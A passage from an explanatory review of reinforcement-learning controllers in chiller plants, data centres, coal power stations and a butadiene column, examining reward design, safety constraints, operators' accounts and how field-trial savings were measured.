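The limits hold if the predictions are right, and one standard deviation is not a large margin for error. Ten networks trained on the same data can also all make similar wrong predictions. BCOOLER broke some observation constraints during the trials, about as often as the conventional rules did.

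### Why BCOOLER had no penalty weights

Luo and colleagues decided against penalizing breaches of the observation constraints because they found it very hard to elicit specific penalty values, although a penalty would seem to suit constraints where small breaches were acceptable. Their difficulty is plausible because the smallest safe penalty in the earlier worked example doubled between a mild day and a hot afternoon, and BCOOLER would have needed a value for each of its 24 observation constraints.

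The filter lets managers state a limit in degrees or gallons per minute, and the networks supply the safety margin. Many RL systems instead train a neural network to output the command directly. Luo and colleagues expected that making such a network respect all the constraints would take careful tuning of the trade-offs between them, which searching through candidate commands avoided.

However, a filter ignores how far a prediction is from the limit. It accepts water at 44.7°F as readily as water at 43°F, so the software gives up any spare cooling that costs energy. It also rejects a prediction of 45.1°F just as it rejects one of 50°F. On a very hot day when every candidate breaks some limit, a penalty would lead the controller to the least bad option, but BCOOLER has no candidates left and hands control to the rules.

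Some evidence from data centres suggests that correcting commands works better than penalising bad results. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey, describes a controller that first learned by imitation and then had its unsafe commands corrected by software before they took effect. It broke temperature limits far less often than a controller trained with penalty terms. Because only the first controller learned by imitation, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the correction.

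### Wear and the number of chillers

To limit wear from frequent starts, one constraint allowed a chiller to turn on and off no more than once every two hours. The decision to switch one off therefore depended on whether the remaining chillers could carry the load for the next two hours, or 24 steps, but BCOOLER predicted only three steps ahead. Its other commands, such as changes in water flow, required predictions only 5 to 15 minutes ahead.

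Luo and colleagues therefore used rules, rather than the learned part, to decide how many chillers to run. They based the rules on engineering knowledge and the plant's historical data. The learned part receives the number of chillers and chooses the rest of the command, including the number of pumps and cooling towers. BCOOLER did not control the order in which the chillers take turns. Controlling it would have been harder still, because the order can change only every few weeks and the running hours have to balance out over a similar period.

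Using hand-written rules to set the number of running chillers is a sensible way to protect the machines, because the reward doesn't have to include a penalty for starting a chiller. The drawback is that the number of chillers strongly affects energy use, and BCOOLER could not improve on the rules for this decision.

### Correcting the limits in use

Facility managers can tell whether something is wrong in a particular situation, but listing all the wrong situations in advance, as inequalities, is a different skill that they had never needed before. They worked out the list for BCOOLER with Trane and with Luo and colleagues, and it needed repeated correction.

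Sometimes the limits left no permitted command, because limits that were reasonable individually could conflict with each other. For example, suppose one limit caps a setpoint at 42°F and another allows it to move by only one degree at a time. If an operator has set it to 45°F by hand, every possible command breaks one of the two. When BCOOLER produced no command, engineers traced the conflict and asked the facility manager which limits were necessary.

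The team regularly compared BCOOLER's decisions with those of the conventional rules. Several times, they found that the rules had taken an action that BCOOLER would also have taken if its constraints had allowed it, so Trane and the team relaxed those constraints. Some observation constraints were so tight that both BCOOLER and the rules broke them. In the first plant's data, the team found that some sensors used different units from the constants in the constraints.

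Relaxing a limit because the rules already exceed it is also risky. The rules may exceed it only in certain weather, but the relaxed limit permits this all year unless it includes the same weather condition.

These methods are also much better at finding limits that are too strict than limits that are missing. A limit that is too strict leaves evidence, such as an empty list of candidates, but when a limit is missing the software keeps running, and the only sign may be an odd strategy that somebody has to notice and judge. At the Trane plants, the last protection against a missing limit was the manual switch, which the companies could use without waiting for a broken constraint.

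### Weighted sums in data centres

Other teams did put weights on everything. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe a controller for two server rooms in a commercial data centre in China. It sets the fan speed and the chilled water valve of up to 11 air-cooling units per room, and its reward is

$$r = r_0 - \beta_1\sum_m f_m^3 - \beta_2\sum_n \ln\!\big(1+e^{T_n-\rho_T}\big) - \beta_3\sum_m o_m - \beta_4\sum_m \ln\!\big(1+e^{L_m-\rho_L}\big)$$

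The constant $r_0$ only keeps the reward positive. The fan speeds $f_m$ are cubed because a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed, so two fans at half speed use a quarter of the power of one at full speed. The valve openings $o_m$ represent the smaller amount of energy used elsewhere in the plant to supply chilled water. $T_n$ is a temperature in the cold aisles, where the servers draw in air, and $\rho_T$ is its limit. $L_m$ is the temperature of the air leaving a cooling unit, and the designers added a limit on it after consulting the engineers on site.

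The penalty for warm air starts before the limit. With $\beta_2 = 1$, it is 0.05 three degrees below the limit, 0.31 one degree below, and 0.69 at the limit, and well above the limit it grows by about 1 per degree. This gives the controller a reason to keep some margin, which BCOOLER's filter and a penalty that begins at the limit do not. But the slope at the limit is only half the weight, so in the invented chiller plant of the previous section, where any weight above 6 was enough on a mild day, this curve would need a weight above 12. With a weight of 24, the best temperature would be about 44.2°F, almost a degree below the limit.

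With this approach, Zhan and colleagues observed no thermal safety violations in more than 2,000 hours of operation, and the cold aisles stayed well below their limit. Their problem was easier than BCOOLER's because the penalties cover only two kinds of temperature across many sensors, and one weight can serve for each kind.

Meta's controller had an even simpler job. *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) explains that it sets only the flow of air into the building. It aims to save energy and water while keeping the servers' surroundings within specification, for example by limiting the rise in cold aisle temperature. Meta does not state how many litres of water count as much as a kilowatt-hour, but the weighting hardly matters here because saving energy and saving water don't conflict. Less air always means less fan power, and in hot, dry weather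 it also means less water for cooling and humidifying. The conflict is between reducing airflow and keeping the servers cool.

### Efficiency against emissions in coal power stations

In a coal-fired power station, the two main goals do need a weight. DeepThermal, an RL system deployed in four such stations in China, recommends settings for valves, fans and other equipment that affect how the coal burns. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepThermal*, define its reward as

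$$r_t = 0.8\,\mathit{Effi}_t + 0.2\,\mathit{Emi}_t$$

where $\mathit{Effi}$ is combustion efficiency and $\mathit{Emi}$ is the reduction in emissions of nitrogen oxides, which are air pollutants. They chose 0.8 because efficiency is the primary concern at many power plants.

The reward gives efficiency a weight of 0.8 and emissions a weight of 0.2, but their relative influence also depends on the units, which the definition does not give. In one test at the Langfang power station, efficiency rose from 93.34 to 93.99 per cent, and nitrogen oxides fell from 128.46 to 118.61 milligrams per cubic metre. If the reward used these raw numbers, the gain in efficiency would add $0.8 \times 0.65 = 0.52$ and the fall in emissions would add $0.2 \times 9.85 = 1.97$, so emissions would dominate despite their smaller weight. Efficiency has the stated priority only if the designers first put both quantities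 on comparable scales.

The plant tests are consistent with a priority on efficiency. Efficiency rose in all six tests that Zhan and colleagues report, with maximum gains of 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points, while nitrogen oxides stayed roughly level in most of them. Zhan and colleagues estimate that a gain of half a percentage point saves a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. The tests compared conditions before and after an hour or two of following the advice, so something else that changed in the meantime could have caused the gains.

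DeepThermal handles safety with both weights and a limit. It adds a cost when the plant misses the required power output or when pressure or temperature leaves its range. Experts chose a weight for each cost. Training adjusts a Lagrange multiplier to keep the expected total, with later costs discounted, below a single threshold. This threshold does not limit each kind of breach separately. If a unit of pressure breach weighs 5 and a unit of temperature breach weighs 1, a threshold of 10 allows two units of pressure breach or ten of temperature breach, and the controller will choose whichever gains more reward.

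Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, class this technique among those that encourage a controller to respect limits without guaranteeing that it will. They note that most limits in power systems must hold at every instant, which a limit on a total does not ensure. DeepThermal relies on an operator to guard against this. The screen shows the recommended value under the current one, in red or yellow if the two are far apart, and the operator decides what to change. This may also be why expert weights were good enough for DeepThermal when Luo and colleagues could not get usable ones, since a badly chosen weight does less harm when a person carries out every command.

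### The butadiene column

The public record includes the requirements and tests for the column at Yokkaichi, but not the reward. JSR, the column's owner at the time, set the controller the task of balancing liquid level, purity and steam use, which its operators had been doing by hand.

An early version of the requirements is in the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), a Japanese government document about AI in chemical plants and refineries. The controller had to match manual operation, then achieve higher energy efficiency while maintaining quality. The document also shows a method for getting requirements out of plant staff. For each system, a form asks what the plant needs in use, and next to this what the software's output must satisfy to provide it. It has separate headings for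 avoiding risk and for performance. For the column, the entries were:

| What the plant needs | What the software must do |
|---|---|
| Never exceed the equipment's safe operating range | Keep its output within a matching range |
| Stable output in varied conditions | Keep its prediction accuracy above a certain level |
| Better energy efficiency than before | Propose settings that keep energy indicators above a certain level |

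The form has no entry for purity or liquid level, although the requirements above it include quality. The omission did little harm because the software only made recommendations at that stage, and an operator judged each one. It shows how easily people can leave out a goal they all take for granted when they turn written requirements into a specification.

Staff at the plant later told Yokogawa that the controller keeps the level within 5 per cent of the target. They would like to narrow this to about 2 per cent, which they expect would further reduce the operators' workload.

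Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, by a Yokogawa vice president, gives a separate definition of success. The column had to run stably by itself and continuously make on-spec product, mainly with recovered heat, for at least 30 days entirely under the controller. It ran under the controller for 35 days.

Testing whether the product is on-spec is valuable because it checks the result directly. The liquid level is a proxy for purity, as supply water temperature is for comfort, and a controller could in principle hold the level perfectly while something else spoiled the butadiene, which a product test would reveal. The BCOOLER record has no comparable test for comfort, only the sensors that the constraints already used. The on-spec test is pass-or-fail, though, so a controller that saved steam by letting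 purity slip to the edge of the specification would also pass.

The same government document describes a contrasting project by ENEOS Corporation and the AI firm Preferred Networks. Their software learned to predict a plant's behaviour from past data, without RL, and then searched for good settings. They converted production and energy use into money and set a minimum for the total. Using money solves DeepThermal's problem with units, since prices supply the weights and anyone can check them, but it works only for things that have a price. The project handled the operators' workload separately, with a target of keeping the number of alarms caused by disturbances as close to zero as possible.

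### Turning operators' knowledge into a reward

Landry, McArthur and colleagues, in *Development of the Reward Function to support Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, started from what operators knew. They worked on a heat recovery chiller, which moves heat from a building's cooling system to its heating system, in a university laboratory building in Toronto. The controller would adjust two temperature setpoints within fixed ranges, in steps of about 0.5 °C. It was still a plan when they published the design, and installation was scheduled for early 2022.

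Combining operators' experience with historical data gave them three facts about the machine. It saves money when at least one of its compressors is running. With none running it saves nothing, and heat can leak from the main heating loop into the chiller's loop. Repeatedly dropping from two compressors to none strains the machine and could make it fail early. They concluded that this last pattern deserved a harsh penalty. The reward they wrote was

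$$R_t = \epsilon\,\rho_t\,CS_t + (CS_t - CS_{t-1})$$

where $CS_t$ is the money saved at step $t$, including carbon taxes. $\rho_t$ is 1 if any compressor is running and 0 if none is, and $\epsilon$ is a number between 0 and 1. The part in brackets rewards an increase in savings and punishes a fall. Stopping both compressors makes the savings collapse, so the controller gets a very large negative reward.

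However, the bonus for restarting the compressors cancels the penalty for stopping them. Suppose the machine saves 10 per step while running and nothing while stopped, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. Four steps of steady running earn 1 each, for a total of 4. If the compressors stop for the second step and restart for the third, the rewards are 1, −10, 11 and 1, for a total of 3. The controller loses only the 1 that it would have earned by running during the second step. Discounting future rewards makes a restart slightly less attractive, but the difference is small when the discount factor is near 1.

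So the reward discourages standing still but barely penalizes cycling, which was the operators' concern. A fixed penalty for each compressor start would target cycling directly, as would a minimum time between starts like the one for BCOOLER's chillers. Checking the reward takes a few lines of arithmetic, but the check has to cover a full cycle, because the step in which the compressors stop would by itself suggest that the penalty works.

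### Wishes that nobody wrote down

Design records contain only the aims that somebody put into words, and often not all of those. Luo and colleagues give the number of BCOOLER's constraints and a few examples, but no full list. The reward ignores noise, pump wear and the water that the cooling towers evaporate, and a reader cannot tell whether any constraint covers them. At Yokkaichi, reducing the operators' workload was an aim from the start but does not appear in the 2021 form, though automating the valves happened to achieve it.

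Some preferences could not have been included in BCOOLER's specification even if a manager had mentioned them, because each observation constraint had to concern one specific sensor whose reading the controller could affect. If a room has no sensor, for example, its occupants' comfort can be specified only through a proxy.

Past operating data can reflect some of these unwritten preferences. If operators have always avoided a fan speed that makes the ducts rattle, the plant's logs contain few examples of it, and a controller that stays close to the logs will avoid it too without being told to. Training for Zhan and colleagues' data centre controller penalises the squared difference between its commands and those in the logs. DeepThermal's training reduces the reward for simulated situations that look unlike the historical data. These terms are meant to keep the controller away from situations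 where its predictions are unreliable, but they also preserve operators' habits, both good and wasteful.

BCOOLER's penalty for uncertainty has a similar effect, but the commands it came to favor no longer had to resemble anything the building's engineers would have chosen. The conventional rules had repeated the same few settings so often that the networks could not learn from the rules' data what each command did. Luo and colleagues eventually trained only on data BCOOLER itself had produced, although the rules had produced about ten times as much. From then on, the penalty favored commands BCOOLER had already tried.

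## Strategies that surprised operators, in their own accounts

Few operators have publicly described working alongside an RL controller. The main accounts come from Google's data centres and the butadiene column at Yokkaichi, and in both cases the companies behind the controller published them.

### Google's data centres

Google's first system, in 2016, only recommended changes, which operators vetted and made themselves. DeepMind and Google used past readings from thousands of sensors to train neural networks that predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data centre's total energy use to the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not break an operating limit.

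By 2018 a newer system was sending commands directly to the cooling equipment every five minutes, and operators could switch it off at any time. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, write that the idea of direct control came from the operators, who had learned some new practices from the 2016 system, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment, but found that following its advice took too much effort and supervision. Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, was amazed that the new system learned to "take advantage of winter conditions and produce colder than normal water", which reduced the energy needed for cooling.

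Peter Pellerzi, an engineer who builds Google's data centres, gave a later account in *The One With Data Centers and Peter Pellerzi*, a Google podcast episode recorded in 2025. He watched the system begin to turn down a chiller and wondered what it was doing. He then saw that it had raised the fan and pump speeds slightly, which gave the same cooling for less power. He says the system uses weather forecasts to adjust the plant for conditions two hours ahead. He also says machine learning is not his speciality, so his report of what the plant did is probably more reliable than his explanation of why.

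### Spreading the load

The advice to use more equipment makes sense for fans, although it sounds wasteful, because a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed (the third fan law in EASA's *Fan Laws and System Resistance Curves*), while airflow rises only in proportion to speed. If a cooling tower fan draws 40 kW at full speed, then at half speed it moves half the air and draws $40 \times (1/2)^3 = 5$ kW. Two fans at half speed therefore move as much air as one at full speed, but draw 10 kW instead of 40 kW.

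With $n$ identical fans sharing the work, each runs at $1/n$ of full speed, and the total power as a fraction of the original is

$$n \times \left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^3 = \frac{1}{n^2}$$

Three fans would draw about 4.4 kW. Adding the second fan saves 30 kW, and adding the third saves less than 6 kW. Real fans use slightly more power than the formula predicts. According to a design manual on ManualsOnline, a fan at half speed draws about 15 per cent of its full power, so two fans would draw 12 kW.

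Using more cooling towers also makes the water colder for the same airflow, because the water has a larger surface from which to evaporate. Petrus, Mohiuddin and Ricart (2018), in *Optimizing a Chiller Plant Control Strategy*, advise running as many towers as possible, as long as each still gets the minimum water flow its manufacturer specifies.

The saving depends on the machines slowing down when they share the work. In *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization*, an earlier Google paper, Gao trained a neural network on about two years of data, then changed one input at a time to see how the predicted PUE responded. Adding cooling towers lowered the predicted PUE, but adding pumps raised it when their speed stayed fixed, because each extra pump moved more water than the plant needed.

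Adding chillers also raised energy use, since a chiller becomes less efficient at low load. But Petrus and colleagues point out that a second chiller can save energy at high load. Both effects appear in the Trane plant data from Luo and colleagues, where two chillers were less efficient than one at 200 tons and more efficient at 800. The data cover only periods when the outdoor wet-bulb temperature was between 55 and 60°F.

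An invented chiller behaves in the same way if it needs 50 kW just to run, plus an amount that grows faster than the load $L$:

$$P(L) = 50 + 0.3L + 0.0004L^2$$

Two of these chillers sharing the load draw $2P(L/2) = 100 + 0.3L + 0.0002L^2$.

| Load (tons) | One chiller (kW) | Two chillers (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 126 | 168 |
| 500 | 300 | 300 |
| 800 | 546 | 468 |

Running the second chiller always adds 50 kW, but above 500 tons, working each machine less hard saves more than that. On a real plant, the crossover would also move with the condenser water temperature, because that changes how hard the compressors work.

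Gamble and Gao don't say which equipment Google's operators learned to spread the load across. Spreading it across more tower fans would work at almost any plant with spare towers, but if the equipment was chillers, the lesson may hold only at that site. Luo and colleagues note that the cooling load in a Google data centre is fairly stable. A site's load could therefore stay above the point at which running another chiller starts to save energy most of the time, and its operators could reasonably treat running more equipment as a general rule. An office building whose load rises from 200 to 800 tons during the day would need to run fewer chillers in the morning and more in the afternoon.

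### Colder water and weather forecasts

In any chiller plant, colder water from the cooling tower can save compressor power. In cold, dry winter air, the tower can produce that water with less fan power, and if the water is cold enough, the compressors may not have to run at all.

When the compressors are already off, though, colder water saves no compressor power, and Gao found that warmer water was then better. In a test at a Google data centre, staff raised the temperature of the water going to the servers by 3°F, partly by raising the setpoint of the cooling towers. Gao compared three weeks at the new temperature with a year and a half at the old one, using only periods with similar server load and wet-bulb temperature. While the towers were cooling on their own, PUE was about 0.005 lower with the warmer water. The warmer water made no such difference while the chillers were running,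 because at that site the chillers start only when the towers are already at full capacity.

Gao's and Fuenffinger's results could both be correct, though they appear to conflict. Colder water can absorb more heat per gallon, so the pumps can slow down. Suppose that water enters the server building at 70°F and leaves at 80°F. If it enters at 65°F and still leaves at 80°F, it warms by 15 degrees instead of 10, so two thirds of the flow is enough. Gao found that pump power, like fan power, rises with the cube of speed, so at two thirds of the speed the pumps would need only about 30 per cent of the power. If they originally drew 100 kW, the colder water would save power overall as long as making it took less than about 70 kW of extra fan power. Gamble and Gao give no temperatures and no breakdown of the savings, so it is unknown whether this happened at Fuenffinger's site.

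Operators also have reasons to keep water at its normal temperature in winter. Google's sites sometimes switch from cooling towers to less efficient dry coolers when the towers might ice up, according to Gao. Petrus and colleagues warn that very cold condenser water can make a chiller trip by reducing the difference in refrigerant pressure inside it. So the usual setting may reflect both a safety margin and habit. A controller that goes below that setting could be making a real improvement or using up a margin that nobody wrote into its constraints, and the energy savings look the same either way.

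The move that puzzled Pellerzi also substitutes fan and pump power for chiller power, but the forecast lets the controller time the change. If cooler air is two hours away, the controller can turn down the chiller early, let the water warm a little and use the towers to cool it again. A rule based only on the current temperature would keep the chiller running until the cool air arrived. If the forecast is wrong, though, the water stays warm and the chiller has to start again.

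### How new the strategies were

The physics behind these strategies was already known. ASHE's *Optimizing Chilled Water Plant Performance*, a 2023 guide for hospital engineers, recommends running the cooling towers in parallel, because this makes the water colder and reduces fan power. It also recommends letting the chilled water and condenser water temperatures follow the weather or the demand, and estimates a saving of 1.5 per cent per degree for each. *Take it to the Limit, Or Just Halfway* describes how to choose the tower's water temperature by calculating how a chiller and tower perform with the fans at full speed and at half speed.

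The ASHE guide is more recent than Google's system, and Petrus and colleagues published their advice a few weeks after Gamble and Gao. Gao's earlier paper is better evidence that the strategy wasn't new, because it was written at Google before DeepMind joined the work. It uses the fan laws to explain why splitting the load across more towers saves power. Google's engineers therefore knew the principle, at least for towers, even if it was new to the operators who learned it from the 2016 system.

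Operators may know a rule and still find it hard to apply all day. The best number of towers changes with the weather and the load, and a controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. Pellerzi says that a person who had to adjust the knobs every two minutes would go mad. Petrus and colleagues describe how maintenance staff, under pressure to fix a fault quickly, switch a machine to manual control, where it often stays for long periods and wastes energy. They suggest an alarm to remind people that it is still in manual. The best support for this explanation is the Google operators' own complaint. A system they trusted enough to want automated recommended good settings, but they still found it too much work to apply them.

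If the savings come from applying known rules consistently, ordinary automation could provide much of them without any learning. DeepMind argues for learning because the machines affect one another in ways that formulas and intuition often miss, and because nobody can write a rule for every situation. This is plausible, given how many things determine the best condenser water temperature. But neither DeepMind nor Gamble and Gao compared their system with well-tuned automatic rules, so we can't tell from operators' testimony how much of the savings came from new strategies and how much from applying known rules consistently.

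### What Google's savings figures measure

Google and DeepMind have published several figures, each measured differently:

- In 2016, DeepMind reported 40 per cent less energy for cooling at one live data centre, where staff turned the recommendations on and off. The published graph shows a single typical day.
- In 2018, Gamble and Gao reported that direct control began with a 12 per cent improvement and reached around 30 per cent after nine months. The measure was the power needed per ton of cooling, relative to the data centres' performance before AI control.
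- Pellerzi recalled savings of between 15 and 40 per cent, and apologised for quoting numbers from memory.

The 2016 saving is small as a share of a whole site's energy use. DeepMind equates it to a 15 per cent cut in PUE overhead, the energy that does not go to the computers. Google's average PUE in 2013 was 1.12, according to Gao. At a site with that PUE, the overhead would fall from 0.12 to 0.102, saving about 1.6 per cent of the site's total energy use. Given the size of Google's electricity bill, this is still a lot of money.

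The comparison in the 2018 figure is weaker, because anything else that changed after the baseline period, such as new equipment or repairs, would also affect the result. But Google had restricted the system to a narrow range of settings for safety, so a less cautious version might have saved more. Gamble and Gao attribute the growth in savings from 12 to 30 per cent to more training data. Their graph shows the two rising together, but savings would also have risen alongside any other improvement made steadily over the same nine months.

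PUE is also a flawed target because the power used by the servers' own fans counts as computing energy, and a warmer room can make those fans speed up. Suppose the computers use 1,000 kW and everything else uses 120 kW, for a PUE of 1.12. If a controller saves 20 kW by cooling less and the server fans then draw 30 kW more, PUE improves to 1,130/1,030, or about 1.10, although the data centre uses 10 kW more. Gao acknowledges that PUE is a ratio and does not indicate a facility's total energy use. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Google's controller improved PUE this way, and temperature limits would have left it little room to do so.

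Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that savings figures of this kind are not always comparable and may be of little use to other operators in estimating their own savings. The institute also calls Google's 40 per cent figure, published nearly a decade earlier, the industry's best-known benchmark.

### Phone calls from Yokkaichi

The RL controller ran the two valves of the butadiene column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. A member of the production team received several calls from operators asking if they could stop the AI. He told Yokogawa that the operators were a little nervous at first, because the controller could do things with the valves that they had not thought of. Control Global reports that nobody took over the valves by hand and that the column made no off-spec product.

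These calls are better evidence of surprise than an interview remark made a year or more later, because the operators made them while they were responsible for the running column. The calls are also odd, because they came after the six-month human-in-the-loop phase, and Yokogawa's list of checks before the run included whether veteran operators were satisfied with the controller's instructions.

One possible explanation is that the controller behaved differently during the human-in-the-loop phase. When people carry out some recommendations and skip or delay others, the column stays in conditions that people have chosen, and each new recommendation responds to those conditions. Once the controller acts alone, each move responds to the results of its own earlier moves, and it can reach conditions that nobody saw during the trial. The operators on shift in January may also have been different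 from those who approved the instructions.

Asked whether they had been concerned about AI running the plant, one staff member told Yokogawa that they had "no worries at all", since the safety equipment was in place and they could always stop the AI and go back to normal operation. Another said that the controller sometimes makes valve movements "that humans would never think of" and that people can gain know-how by watching it.

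### What the valves may have been doing

None of the published accounts describes those valve movements. Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023), an interview with a Yokogawa vice president, comes closest, but it covers only the familiar aims of keeping a suitable liquid level and using as much waste heat as possible. In *Smart control, real impact* (2025), Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, all from Yokogawa or its subsidiary KBC, list better level control and heat recovery among the results.

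A member of the production team remarked that a person cannot operate two valves at the same time, while the controller can. As an invented example, suppose that opening valve A by one notch brings in more waste heat and lowers the liquid level by 2 centimetres, while opening valve B by one notch raises the level by 1 centimetre and does not affect the heat. An operator who opens A, waits for the result and then corrects it with B lets the level swing by 2 centimetres, and may avoid using the extra heat to prevent this. A controller can open A by one notch and B by two at the same moment, which keeps the level steady. An operator watching valve B would see it open while the level was fine, which looks like a mistake. This would account for both the nervousness and the steam savings, but it is a guess.

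A graph of the two valve positions and the liquid level over a few hours would settle the question, and the companies must have one, because their software recorded the data. It would also show whether the strange movements caused the savings. Most of the savings may have come from ordinary adjustments made day and night, while the movements that people remember contributed little or were even small mistakes that the next adjustment corrected.

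The claim at Yokkaichi to have learned from the controller is equally hard to check, because nobody there has publicly named a lesson or described running the column by hand in a new way. Google's operators could name a lesson, spreading the load, that others can test against physics and apply elsewhere.

The people giving these accounts also had reasons to be positive. The production team won its company's President's Award for the project, and its comments appear in a customer story published by the firm that sells the controller. Fuenffinger's remark appears in an announcement by the developers of Google's system. These reasons don't make the accounts false, and a marketing department is unlikely to have invented the phone calls. But they do make a surprise that turned out badly much less likely to reach the public, so nobody can use these stories to estimate how often an unexpected strategy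 is a good one.

### Steam savings and four years of operation

When Yokogawa (2023) announced the formal adoption of the Yokkaichi controller after almost a year of testing, it reported a 40 per cent reduction in steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions compared with manual control. According to a footnote, the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the figure covers only one use of steam at one column. The comparison is also with an earlier period, when the weather and the raw material may have been different. However, outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C during the test, so a mild season is unlikely to explain the saving.

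Since steam only makes up for any shortage of waste heat, a modest increase in heat recovery can cut steam use by a large percentage. In an invented example, the column needs 100 units of heat and gets 75 from waste heat, so steam supplies the other 25. Raising the waste heat to 85, an increase of 13 per cent, reduces the steam to 15, a fall of 40 per cent, although the column uses as much heat as before. A controller could therefore save so much steam without separating the butadiene any more efficiently.

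Yokogawa's accounts differ on what happened after the plant's maintenance shutdown in early 2022. The 2023 announcement says that the same control model could remain in use even after changes to the plant, and Donepudi and colleagues write that it resumed without retraining. The customer story says that Yokogawa modified the model using information from ENEOS Materials on how it behaved, and that a new version with even higher stability began operation in April 2022. Perhaps the old version would have worked and the companies chose to improve it anyway. But if the customer story is right, the controller running since April 2022 differs slightly from the one that prompted the phone calls, and Yokogawa may have changed the valve movements that alarmed the operators.

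According to a talk by Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials at a Yokogawa conference, reported by Control Global, by 2026 the controller had been in routine use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, without any problems related to the model. The operators could have gone back to working the valves themselves at any time, so their continued use of the controller is probably the best evidence that they came to trust it.

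The same learning method has since been used at a much larger site, Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that several coordinated controllers now run the removal of acid gases there. Petroleum Australia's *Yokogawa implements AI agents at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* reports initial reductions of 10 to 15 per cent in steam and in amine, the liquid that absorbs the acid gases. Operators at Fadhili may find unexpected movements harder to interpret than the staff at Yokkaichi did, because a strange command from one controller could be a response to another.

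## Field trials against a comparison controller

Google and Yokogawa took most of their savings figures from comparisons with an earlier period, when the weather or the equipment may have been different. A field trial is stricter because it runs the learned controller and the baseline controller on the same plant under conditions that researchers try to match. Three teams have described such trials in enough detail for a reader to judge how well the conditions matched: the BCOOLER team at the two Trane plants, the Darmstadt team at its research factory, and Zhan and colleagues in a Chinese data centre.

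### Taking turns at two chiller plants

One of BCOOLER's plants cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each plant, BCOOLER and the conventional rules alternated daily for three months, so both ran in similar weather. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller also ran on every second Monday and every second Sunday, so neither had all the quiet weekends.

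A building stores heat, so a controller's first hours depend partly on what the other one did the day before. Luo and colleagues therefore left out the two hours after each handover. They sorted the remaining hours into groups by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the two controllers only within the same group. If $h_b$ is the share of hours in group $b$, and $P_b$ is a controller's average power in that group, one way to write the result is

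$$S = \sum_b h_b\,\frac{P_b^{\text{rules}} - P_b^{\text{RL}}}{P_b^{\text{rules}}}$$

The grouping is necessary because BCOOLER might get more of the mild hours, even if each controller runs for, say, 100 hours.

| | Mild hours | Hot hours | Average of all hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 200 kW for 40 hours | 500 kW for 60 hours | 380 kW |
| BCOOLER | 170 kW for 60 hours | 485 kW for 40 hours | 296 kW |
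| Saving | 15% | 3% | 22% |

Most of the 22 per cent figure comes from luck with the weather. Half of the 200 hours were mild, so the matched saving is the average of 15 and 3 per cent, or 9 per cent. The saving is smaller if it is calculated from total energy use instead of by averaging percentages. If both controllers had run for equal numbers of mild and hot hours, the rules would have averaged 350 kW and BCOOLER 327.5 kW, an energy saving of only 6.4 per cent, because the larger percentage saving comes in the hours that use less energy. Luo and colleagues describe an average difference weighted by time, which fits either calculation.

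Matching on load also keeps a trial from counting reduced cooling as an energy saving. A controller could cut its energy use by supplying slightly warmer water, which would remove less heat from the rooms. The measured load would then fall, and the trial would compare those hours with hours when the load was also low under the rules.

BCOOLER saved about 9 per cent at one plant and 13 per cent at the other. Engineers had tuned the conventional rules while preparing the plants for the trial, so the baseline was better than at most plants. Luo and colleagues infer that BCOOLER would save more at an average plant. That is probably true, but an owner could get part of this extra saving by tuning the conventional rules alone.

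The savings were largest in cool weather and at low load. BCOOLER still beat the rules in hot weather and at high load, but by a smaller margin. Luo and colleagues suggest that machines running near full capacity leave few choices to improve on. The cumulative saving also grew during the trial, and they offer three possible reasons: better predictions from more data, software fixes, and autumn weather that left more room for improvement. If the predictions were improving, 9 and 13 per cent would understate what a fully trained BCOOLER could do, whereas if the weather was responsible, a midsummer trial would have found smaller savings. The trial cannot separate these explanations or show which parts of the design mattered, because each variant would have had to run on the plant for weeks.

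### Colder water from the cooling towers

Luo and colleagues compared BCOOLER's commands with those of the rules and described two strategies behind the savings. In the first, BCOOLER replaced the rules' fixed condenser water setpoint with one that varied and was lower on average, which used more fan power to reduce chiller power.

The invented numbers below show how this can save energy. A chiller draws 240 kW when the condenser water is at 80°F, and 3.5 kW less for each degree colder. The tower fans draw 60 kW at full speed, and they have to run faster as the target water temperature gets closer to the outdoor wet-bulb temperature, which is 62°F on a mild day and 50°F on a cool night.

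| Condenser water | Chiller (kW) | Fans, mild day (kW) | Total, mild day (kW) | Fans, cool night (kW) | Total, cool night (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80°F | 240 | 4 | 244 | 1 | 241 |
| 76°F | 226 | 8 | 234 | 1 | 227 |
| 72°F | 212 | 21 | 233 | 2 | 214 |
| 68°F | 198 | 60 | 258 | 4 | 202 |

On the mild day the best of the four settings is 72°F, which saves 11 kW, or 4.5 per cent, compared with 80°F. Lowering it to 68°F wastes energy because the fans have to run at full speed. On the cool night 68°F is best and saves 39 kW, or 16 per cent. No fixed setpoint suits both, and fixing it at 80°F wastes the most energy when the air is cold, which fits the pattern in BCOOLER's savings.

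To check the effect on the real plant, Luo and colleagues compared data points with similar wet-bulb temperature, load, supply water temperature and number of running chillers. Lower condenser water setpoints were associated with lower total power. This is good evidence, but BCOOLER was also choosing pumps and flows at the same time, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the condenser water setpoint. The strategy could not have been found in the old logs, because the rules kept this setpoint fixed.

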